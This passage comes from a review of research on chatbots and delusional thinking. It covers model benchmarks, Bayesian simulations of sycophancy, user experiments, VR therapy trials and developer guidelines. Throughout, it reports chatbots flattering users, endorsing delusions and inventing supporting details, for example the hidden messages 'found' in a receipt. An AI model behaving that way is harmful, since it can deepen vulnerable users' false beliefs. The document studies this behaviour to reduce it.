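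The two findings may be compatible. By turn 116, Lee thinks he can edit reality and the chatbot has renamed itself, so a well-trained model has plenty of evidence that something is wrong. In a real log, the same warning signs may be scattered among hundreds of ordinary messages. The teams also tested different models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A good score in a short test doesn't guarantee good replies to someone who has been talking for months, and some people in the chat-log study had exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

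### Delusions that the user only hints at

Few people describe a delusion in their first message. Martin might begin by asking how far a doorbell camera can see, then whether strangers can hack into one, and mention the men outside only weeks later. A model that answers each question sensibly has done nothing obviously wrong.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The messages are written as if by a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and asks increasingly suspicious questions about technology. By the end he is openly psychotic, and the AI itself has become part of his delusion. Four psychology students rated each reply on whether it treated the messages as a possible mental health problem, and the researchers separately recorded when a model first advised the man to take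 a break from the chatbot.

| Model | First raised a possible mental health problem | First advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Day 22 | Day 22 |
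| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Day 24 | Day 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Day 26 | Never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Never | Never |

As the man got worse, the four models in the last row explained less about technology and gave more emotional support, but they continued to take his account at face value. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only once, on day 3.

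Recommending professional help earlier is not always better. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature medicalisation, because the man had reported only mild oddities by day 3. Someone who asks an innocent question and is told to see a professional may switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Aquilina and colleagues found a related drawback in the same model, which endorsed very few delusions but was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, although their human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive.

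The GPT-5.1 models had a different weakness. They presented themselves as the man's helper and never suggested that he talk to them less, although they were warm and informative and eventually treated the messages as signs of illness. Whether that is a failure depends partly on whether he would have turned to anyone else. The script can't show this, because the man sends the same 30 messages whatever the model replies. Each model also went through the month only once, so a difference of a day or two means little.

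### Do the tests match what users see?

Most of these tests use a model's API, a connection meant for software developers. Ordinary users open an app, which may add hidden instructions, safety filters or memories of earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by running 14 scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT interface and through the API. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies.

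GPT-4o's replies contained nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as escalating the conversation or reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the ChatGPT interface. It also referred users to help 40 times as often in the interface. GPT-5, by contrast, did slightly worse in the interface than through the API. So no simple correction can turn an API score into a prediction of what people will see.

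In the interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The two models suggested help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

A published test score may be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, evidently because OpenAI had changed something in between.

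The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 56 conversations and agreement between graders was moderate. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats, which switch off ChatGPT's memory. DelusionEval didn't include memory either, so neither test covers a feature that could carry a delusion from one conversation to the next.

### A new illness, or an old one with new material?

People have long had delusions about new technology. A psychoanalytic paper of 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients believed that the radio and television were sending them personal messages. Carlbring and Andersson argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) that chatbots are the latest such technology and that "AI psychosis" is a familiar illness. On this view, a man who now believes ChatGPT has chosen him might have believed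 in 1970 that a newsreader had chosen him.

Carlbring and Andersson accept that chatbots differ from newsreaders in an important way, because chatbots reply. A patient who heard a hidden message on the radio had to supply the meaning alone, whereas a chatbot can agree with him and add details. That makes it easier for a chatbot to collude with a delusion, but it doesn't prove that more people become deluded.

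Heavy use may also be a symptom. Someone becoming manic sleeps little, talks a great deal and has one grand idea after another, so we would expect thousands of messages at night even if the chatbot replied perfectly. Someone becoming paranoid may withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot because it seems safer. In both cases, chats would become more frequent just before the crisis without having caused it. They could still make it worse, and the logs give good reason to suspect that some did. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use these models, concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

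Researchers also disagree about what to call these cases. Nicholls and colleagues think "AI psychosis" overstates what clinicians have seen, because most of the reported cases involve delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of psychotic illness. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", which leaves the cause open. Au Yeung and colleagues also want to leave the cause open, but they keep the word psychosis and write "AI-associated psychosis". Torous and colleagues object that the popular label covers several different things, and they classify cases by the role the AI played. A girl with a fever, for example, may need quite different help from a man who has fallen in love with a chatbot.

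Little research has tested the claims made about AI psychosis. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on chatbots and mental health harms. Only seven were mainly about AI psychosis, and much of that work was theoretical.

Changes to the models might provide better evidence. Reports of delusions involving ChatGPT became common about a year after GPT-4o's release, following updates that made it more sycophantic. Nicholls and colleagues call the timing suggestive but note that press attention also grew. If chatbots do worsen delusions, new cases should have become rarer among people who switched from GPT-4o to a model that seldom endorses them. Testing this would require health records linked to data on which model each patient used and when.

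## How can open-ended conversation strengthen a false belief?

The chat logs show chatbots endorsing delusions, but not whether the endorsement made anyone more convinced. Because it would be unethical to test this by trying to make people delusional, researchers have built mathematical models, tested volunteers on ordinary questions and studied the order of messages in real logs.

### A rational user and a chatbot that aims to please

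Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a user has to be gullible to be led astray. They simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief as evidence comes in. The user wants to know whether a statement is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts out 50% sure. In the simulation the statement is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

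1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so in about 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. In an impartial reply it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
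4. The user revises the belief, and the next round begins.

The user wrongly assumes that every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies their odds for the answer it supports by 1.5 (60 divided by 40). If one answer gets 12 more supporting replies than the other, the user's confidence in it rises from 50% to over 99%. The chatbot always supports the user's latest message, whichever answer that message favours. But if chance moves the user towards the false answer, they state it more often, so the chatbot supports it more often and they become more certain of it.

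Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Very few did with an impartial chatbot. The share was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached half when all of them were. In that case the replies contained no information about the world, and users ended up sure of whichever answer they had first leaned towards. The researchers cite a rough estimate that leading models in 2025 were sycophantic 50 to 70% of the time.

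A chatbot that made things up at random also misled some users, but always fewer than one that made things up to please them. Random errors don't depend on the user's opinion, so they tend to cancel out.

### Five agreeable replies

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that Martin has a new idea that the neighbour upstairs is working with the people outside, and he thinks there is a 5% chance it is true. He raises it with a chatbot five times, and the chatbot agrees each time. He thinks each reply would be twice as likely if the idea were true as if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, each reply doubles his odds that the idea is true.

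| Replies so far | Odds that the idea is true | Martin's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

Martin's arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong to count each reply as evidence. If the chatbot produced whatever replies would please him, it would have agreed whether or not the neighbour was involved, so its agreement should leave his estimate at 5%.

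Real chatbots are somewhere in between. Suppose Martin's chatbot agrees automatically in 80% of its replies and gives an honest assessment in the other 20%. Suppose also that an honest assessment would support a true idea two times in three and a false one one time in three. If Martin can't tell which replies are honest, each agreement should multiply the odds by only about 1.08, so five agreements would raise his confidence to 7% instead of 63%.

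The same arithmetic shows why enacting a belief differs from endorsing it. When Anna, speaking as the avatar, says "You won't last five minutes out there", Martin knows she would say it whether or not anyone was outside. Hearing it, however often, therefore doesn't change the odds that someone is there. This protects him only while he remembers that she is playing a role.

### Would honesty or a warning help?

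Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies in their model. The first, stopping the chatbot from making things up, reduced the number of misled users, but even 10% sycophancy still raised it significantly above the level with no sycophancy. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. If each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, the chance that at least one of two does is 64%. A user who keeps stating the falsehood to a fully sycophantic chatbot would therefore hear true evidence for it in almost two-thirds of rounds.

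The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. They then worked out how often it was from the pattern of its replies. Far fewer of them became sure of the falsehood, but still more did than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, users spotted the pattern and stopped trusting the replies.

Combining the remedies did not remove the problem either. Warned users did worse with a truthful sycophant than with one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

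The remaining risk for warned users is small, though. If they start from even odds and make the right assumptions about the chatbot, a general result in probability theory implies that they will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. For unwarned users, the rate was as high as one in two. The most dramatic results therefore depend on users falsely assuming that the chatbot is impartial, which readers could easily miss because the paper's title refers to "ideal Bayesians". Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

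Real people may also respond to a warning less sensibly than the simulated user. The researchers cite press reports of two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept talking to them.

The model leaves out fear, tiredness, and any way for the user to check a belief outside the conversation, such as asking friends. The simulated user also starts at 50% confidence, which suits an open question better than the idea that a neighbour is a spy, and spirals are rarer when the user starts out more sceptical. Most importantly, the simulated user would give up the false belief given enough good evidence, whereas a person with a delusion, by definition, holds on to it despite such evidence. The model shows how someone could become confident of something false, but not how that confidence becomes a delusion.

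### Does agreement change what volunteers believe?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on people. They first showed mathematically that if a chatbot makes up examples to fit a person's guess, and the person treats them as fresh evidence, each person grows more confident in their own guess, but beliefs averaged over many people get no closer to the truth.

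In their experiment, 557 volunteers had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, made a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sets, and they guessed again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" would feel they were right after seeing 8-10-12, but 2-8-14 would show them they were wrong.

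| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of the group found the rule. This suggests the choice of evidence matters more than flattery, although the groups were too small to be sure.

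The rise of 5.4 points is modest, but confidence fell sharply among people who saw random examples. It fell less sharply among those whose guesses the chatbot contradicted, and stayed about the same among people who saw confirming examples or used the chatbot without special instructions. The figure for random examples is a little uncertain because 16% of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The task also took only about five minutes, and the chatbot supplied all the evidence.

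A much larger experiment found that a sycophantic chatbot can still moderate people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to neither.

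The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart. The extra-sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not push people significantly further apart than no chat.

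Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the facts and counterarguments and took the flattery into account, rather like the warned user in the simulation. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. People had less opportunity to do this in the number puzzle, because they could learn only from the examples the chatbot selected.

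Other experiments have mixed results. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary models had no such effect in that experiment. In the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident after talking to an AI, but the increase was not significantly larger when the AI was more sycophantic.

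*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test, a three-week experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. The AI kept no memory between sessions, so the experiment could not show what happens when an AI returns to the same idea for weeks.

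Agreement alone therefore doesn't reliably make people more confident in ordinary beliefs. None of these experiments tested people with delusions, who may find it harder to discount a pleasing reply. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, which researchers call jumping to conclusions.

### Two accounts of a feedback loop

Psychiatrists have proposed that a chatbot's agreement is only part of how a false belief grows stronger. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe a process they call "bidirectional belief amplification". The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In their account, the user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which becomes part of the conversation and shapes the chatbot's next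 reply.

Dohnány and colleagues tested whether a chatbot and a user can reinforce each other's paranoia by simulating 300 conversations, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a worried employee and another playing the chatbot. Each conversation began with the employee wondering why colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. For each additional point in one side's message, the other side's next message tended to score higher, by 0.45 points when the chatbot was replying and 0.37 when the employee was. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no person took part. The simulations therefore show that two language models can increase the paranoia in each other's messages, but they don't show that a human user would respond the same way. The researchers also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

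The second account, from *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), is the "amplification spiral", which combines three tendencies in chatbots: mirroring, in which the chatbot picks up the user's wording and style; personalisation, in which it builds on the user's own history and ideas; and sycophancy.

A chatbot that personalises its replies can do much more than agree with a false belief. In one case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It sycophantically praised his eye, then claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Agreement alone would have left him with a vague suspicion, but this reply gave him new details to believe.

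Augustin and colleagues say there is evidence for each tendency separately, but that their combined effect is still a hypothesis. Other parts of the two accounts are at a similar stage.

| Part of the loop | How it might strengthen a belief | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | The chatbot seems to understand the user unusually well | Chatbots adapt to users' language early in a chat, and users gradually adapt to theirs. Nobody has shown that this affects delusions. |
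| Personalisation | The belief gains details from the user's own life | Chat logs and press reports contain examples, but no experiment has measured the effect on conviction. |
| Memory | Old themes return and start to feel like a continuing story | A long history made some models' replies riskier. The effect on users is conjecture. |
| Role-play | A shared fiction gradually becomes something the user believes | Some logs seem to follow this course. Nobody knows how often it happens. |
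| Long sessions | The user gets more replies and has less time for other sources | Conversations ran longer after some kinds of chatbot message, but keen users may also prompt those messages. |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that a warm tone and instant replies may also make a chatbot's statements more persuasive. Companies can change both features, so researchers could test each one separately.

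### Lost sleep and fewer people

Both accounts also involve factors outside the conversation, such as sleep. Someone who chats all night loses sleep, which can itself bring on psychosis. Morrin and colleagues report that night-time use and lost sleep often accompany growing conviction in the published cases. They also accept that the illness may come first, as it may with heavy use in general.

Augustin and colleagues summarise a published case in which a patient's psychosis returned after the patient went back to using a chatbot. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotics, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot contributed to the relapse.

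Withdrawing from other people could help a false belief persist because friends offer more ordinary explanations. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) draws on an older theory that isolation maintains psychotic beliefs by cutting people off from such explanations. If Martin told his sister about the neighbour, she might mention that the man works nights. A chatbot could suggest this too, but only as a guess, because it doesn't know him.

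The evidence that chatbots cause social withdrawal is weaker. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people who used the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social contacts than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people.

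*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being, although lonely people may also be more likely to seek out an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) identifies two studies as the strongest evidence that AI companions replace human company, a four-week randomised trial and a panel followed for 12 months. Neither study had a comparison group without AI. The same review describes a six-week study in which people who used a chatbot felt less lonely and more connected to their university than people who received no intervention. The effect may depend on whether the chatbot encourages people to see others or replaces that contact.

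### Why the chatbot may drift too

A chatbot bases each reply on its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, and developers train language models to continue text plausibly. Once the chatbot has told Martin that the neighbour's footsteps follow a pattern, a reply that develops the pattern fits the conversation better than one that retracts the claim. One bad reply can therefore make the next more likely, even if Martin adds nothing.

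Even small cues can influence what a language model writes next. Augustin and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o had to complete a sentence about the job of a man who likes yellow, and it wrote that he was a school bus driver.

Conversations can also drift with no human present. Morrin and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic let copies of its Claude 4 model talk freely to each other. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies turned to spiritual or meditative language within about 30 turns, though nobody had trained them specifically to do this.

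Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for drift in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, essentially the same logs that Moore and colleagues had analysed earlier. The researchers labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much earlier delusional messages from the person and from the chatbot each raised the odds that a later message would be delusional.

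| Influence | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Turns for the influence of one message to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later replies | 3.0 times | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.5 times | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot at first, but the effect soon faded, so it was low on average. The chatbot's own delusional replies influenced it for longer, and their effect built up. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start these episodes and chatbots keep them going. If so, a chatbot that avoids flattery could still keep giving delusional replies, because it would be staying consistent with its own earlier replies rather than with the user.

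A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user also fitted the data significantly better than one that didn't. This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed in the same way without them, but it isn't proof. The method shows only that one message helps to predict another, and something outside the chat, such as a bad night or an argument at home, could affect both. Human raters also judged that about a quarter of the chatbot messages labelled delusional, and a third of the user messages, were not delusional.

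The chatbot's apparent influence on itself has another possible explanation. If a conversation stays on the same delusional subject for an hour, many replies in a row will be delusional whether or not each one leads to the next. Researchers could test between these explanations without involving patients. They could take a real log, replace the chatbot's delusional replies with sensible ones, leave the user's messages unchanged, and see whether the model's next reply still endorsed the delusion.

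## Can software engage with such content safely without a therapist speaking?

A therapist who talks about a delusion can notice trouble and change approach. The therapist also works within a structure that includes a suitable patient, a goal, a limited number of sessions and rules for stopping. A chat with a general assistant usually has neither a therapist nor this structure, so when it goes badly, we can't tell which of the two would have prevented the harm.

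Some treatments keep the structure but let software do some or all of the talking.

| Arrangement | Who speaks to the patient | Structure | Who else is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVATAR therapy | The therapist, as herself and as the avatar | A planned course with a goal and an end | The therapist |
| Automated virtual reality therapy | Mostly a scripted coach | A planned course with a goal and an end | A staff member in the room |
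| AI-voiced avatar (in development) | An AI, as the avatar | Probably a similar course | A trained support worker |
| General assistant | An AI | Little, unless the user or the company adds some | Usually nobody |

### A scripted coach in a virtual café

*Automated virtual reality therapy to treat agoraphobic avoidance and distress* (Freeman, Lambe and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of gameChange, a headset program for people with psychosis who are too anxious to go about everyday life. A virtual coach explains that the treatment involves entering a feared situation without the usual defences to find out how safe it is. The patient then chooses a place, such as a bus, a pub, a small shop or the street outside their front door.

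Each place has five levels of difficulty, and the virtual people stand closer or interact more at the harder levels. Some levels include games that make the patient the centre of attention. In the café, a child blows bubbles, and the patient has to burst them by stepping towards the other customers while everyone watches.

The program processes very little of what patients say. They answer the coach by moving a slider or touching a labelled ball. When a virtual barista offers tea or coffee, the software detects that the patient has replied and continues. If Martin told this coach about the men outside his flat, it couldn't agree with him or add another man at the back door, but it also couldn't ask him about them.

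A clinical psychologist, assistant psychologist or peer support worker was also in the room. Some had never delivered any kind of therapy. They had half a day of training and then weekly supervision. They set up the equipment, introduced the ideas, and helped patients plan and review practice in the real world. Among patients whose treatment the pandemic didn't disrupt, sessions totalled 392 minutes on average, including 145 in virtual reality. The coach can fairly be called automated, but patients spent nearly two-thirds of the session time outside the headset.

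The trial randomly assigned 346 patients in nine English health service trusts to gameChange plus usual care or to usual care alone. Treatment took about six sessions over six weeks. The main questionnaire measured how many of eight tasks the patient was too anxious to do. The tasks ranged from standing outside one's home for five minutes to sitting alone in a café for ten.

At six weeks, the gameChange group avoided 0.47 fewer tasks than the usual-care group (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.88), an effect size of 0.18. Their distress about the tasks was 4.33 points lower on an 80-point scale, an effect size of 0.26. Both effects are small on average, and neither was still significant at 26 weeks. However, the effects differed greatly between patients.

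| Tasks avoided at the start | Patients assessed at 26 weeks | Difference at 6 weeks | Difference at 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 0.26 more | None |
| 1 to 2 | 88 | 0.08 more | 0.10 more |
| 3 to 5 | 93 | 0.34 fewer | 0.33 more |
| 6 to 8 | 78 | 1.63 fewer | 2.06 fewer |

Six months later, patients who had been avoiding almost everything could do about two more tasks than similar patients who had only usual care. For someone who can't leave home alone, that might mean walking down the street and getting to a shop. The researchers chose this breakdown after seeing the data, which is a reason for caution. But in an analysis they had planned in advance, patients with more fearful thoughts at the start also benefited more. People who avoided nothing at the start had no room to improve on this measure, which partly explains the small average effect.

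gameChange is only indirect evidence about delusions. It treats fear of going out, whatever the cause, and patients didn't need to have a delusion to join. Paranoia fell slightly more with gameChange than with usual care, but the difference wasn't significant.

The safety results are reassuring for this kind of program. Nine gameChange patients had 12 serious adverse events and seven usual-care patients had eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The independent committee judged that none of the 12 was related to the treatment. But only about 160 people used the headset at least once, so the true rate of treatment-related serious events could still be as high as about 2%. The trial also excluded people with active plans for suicide, and more than 90% of its patients took antipsychotics.

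Nobody in the gameChange trial used the program alone, so Freeman and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of the staff member, whose contribution they "presume" was important. The program can fairly be described as a way for someone with little training to deliver a treatment that would otherwise need a therapist. Freeman also co-founded Oxford VR, the company set to sell it.

### Four sessions on a virtual beach

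THRIVE, a second program from the same team, targeted delusions. In *Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy*, Freeman, Lister and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 patients who had believed for at least three months that others meant to harm them, and were at least 50% sure of it. They offered everyone four sessions over about four weeks, each with 30 minutes in a headset, and 85% of each group attended all four.

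Half the patients went to a virtual shopping centre, where a coach encouraged them to drop their defences in a lift, a café, a clothes shop and a central hall. The other half went to a beach, a forest or a lake with nobody else there and listened to recorded exercises, such as relaxing their muscles or letting worries float by. A psychologist or assistant psychologist stayed with patients in both groups throughout and helped them plan practice between sessions.

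| Average conviction in the delusion | Shopping centre with a coach | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| After treatment (4 weeks) | 52.1% | 56.6% |
| At 24 weeks | 51.9% | 53.0% |

After adjustment for starting scores, the difference at four weeks was 2.16 points in favour of the coach, with a confidence interval from 12.77 points better to 8.44 points worse. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 15-point advantage, which this result makes unlikely, but a smaller one of perhaps 10 points is still possible.

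This was surprising because in the group's earlier experiment, with a live therapist, patients who dropped their defences did much better than those who only entered the same situations. In THRIVE, the comparison group didn't enter a feared situation at all, yet their conviction fell by 22 points.

Both treatments might work, perhaps because calmer people find threats less believable. Alternatively, the staff member, the novelty of the headset or the expectation of getting better might have helped both groups, or patients might have improved anyway. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't separate these possibilities.

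Expectation probably explains only part of the change. Patients who found their treatment more credible at the first session tended to be less convinced of their beliefs at the end, but the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in conviction. Four sessions may also have been too few for the coach's method to show an advantage.

Patients' behaviour between sessions doesn't settle the question either. The coach was supposed to work by getting people to drop their defences and learn that they were safe. Patients in the relaxation group dropped their defences and came to feel safer about as much as those with the coach, although their sessions weren't designed to teach this. They were told to practise relaxing in places that made them anxious, which may have led some of them to go out and test their fears.

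The relaxation result suggests that a person's conviction can fall this much without anyone discussing the delusion, so software may be worth offering in a clinic even if it doesn't engage with the content. Some of the improvement may come from spending a pleasant, predictable hour with a member of staff, as with befriending in the Feeling Safe trial.

The shopping-centre group had ten serious adverse events in seven patients, and the relaxation group had seven events in five patients. Most were hospital admissions, usually for physical illness, and one patient died of a long-standing physical condition. An independent reviewer linked none of the events to the trial. Freeman and colleagues found that patients felt slightly less physical discomfort after their first session in the headset than before it.

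### An avatar with an AI voice

Both of those programs follow a script. A team at King's College London is attempting something harder in a project called AVATAR-AI. According to NIHR Maudsley BRC's *AVATAR*, a project page from a research centre that supports the work, AI-powered agents will speak for the avatars, and the team hopes to show that it can train a "widely available" workforce to support the treatment. Wellcome's *AVATAR*, an article by the charity that funds the project, describes automated English dialogues that would reduce the training people need to deliver the therapy.

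The appeal is clear, since few clinics can spare the experienced, closely supervised therapists that the current therapy uses.

In 2025 Rus-Calafell and colleagues described the project as "soon to be commenced", and neither the research centre nor the funder reports any results with patients. A separate Wellcome-funded study in Ethiopia and India, which runs until 2027, adapts the existing therapy to other cultures and doesn't test the AI version.

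The published descriptions don't specify exactly how the support worker and the AI would divide the therapist's job. An AI could speak as the avatar while a human coached the patient. That person could still stop the dialogue, but would need to recognise when to do so.

Playing the avatar well is also hard for a language model. A model trained to be agreeable might soften the insults or concede in the first session, and one patient in the first UK trial left because the avatar turned nice.

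A more serious risk is that the software will make up details. When Martin asked the avatar how many people were outside, Anna dropped the role to avoid making up a number. A language model could easily answer "six" because a number fits the conversation. Martin might know that a computer was speaking and still go home thinking about six people outside. Developers could limit the avatar to sentences that the patient has reported, but it would then be more like a script and less able to respond.

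These are predictions, and the team may solve the problems. A first study would need to check what the AI says when a patient goes off topic, how often the support worker has to step in, and whether patients get worse more often than with a therapist. Comparing only average scores at the end would miss the first two.

There is little evidence on other language-model tools for people with psychosis. The best-known trial of a chatbot therapist, which tested Dartmouth College's Therabot in 2025, enrolled people with depression, anxiety or eating problems and excluded those with active psychosis. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them and stepped in when necessary, so the trial did not test an unsupervised chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson think specialised systems could support care, but their example from psychosis is a pilot study in which ChatGPT helped researchers write a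 symptom questionnaire. Experts can correct the wording of a questionnaire before any patient sees it.

### Why conspiracy theories may be easier to shift

One experiment suggests that conversations with AI can weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

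The result is evidence against the idea that arguing always makes people hold their beliefs more firmly. It also shows that an AI can use its fluency to weaken a false belief when instructed to. But there are good reasons to doubt that this would work as well for delusions.

The most important difference between a conspiracy belief and a delusion like Martin's is the evidence available. People who think the moon landings were faked rely on public claims about shadows and flags, and a model can answer each claim with facts from its training. Martin's evidence is a voice, footsteps on the stairs and a parked van. A model has no record of who was outside his flat last night, so it can suggest other explanations but can't show him that they are right.

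Martin also keeps getting new evidence for his belief. Explaining why a flag appears to wave on the moon addresses a single observation, but Martin hears another warning the next morning. The participants also weren't patients, and delusions are by definition beliefs that resist evidence. Some people's delusions include the AI itself, so they may see its rebuttal as part of the plot.

Such conversations may still help some people. Someone who has only begun to suspect a neighbour may be more like the people in the experiment than like a patient who has held a belief for ten years. A trial could test this, with a clinician following up anyone who became more distressed.

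### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In October 2025 the company extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, summarised the new guidance as acknowledging feelings "without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs".

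Anthropic's instructions for its Claude models, published in August 2025, similarly required Claude not to reinforce beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis, and to state its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or talking down to the person. Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are more general. They rule out encouraging self-harm and making false statements that could seriously damage someone's health or safety, which would cover endorsing at least some delusions.

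Independent audits of these companies' models have shown that a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI has published the most detail about how it tried to make its models follow such rules. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the models' replies or advised on the general approach. OpenAI then trained an updated version of GPT-5 and reported improvement on three measures in conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems.

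| What OpenAI compared | Who judged the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Updated GPT-5 with the August version, on over 1,000 difficult test conversations | An automated system | 92% followed OpenAI's rules, up from 27% |
| Updated GPT-5 with the August version, in real use | OpenAI's own estimate | 65% fewer replies that broke the rules |
| Updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, on difficult conversations | Clinicians | 39% fewer undesirable replies |

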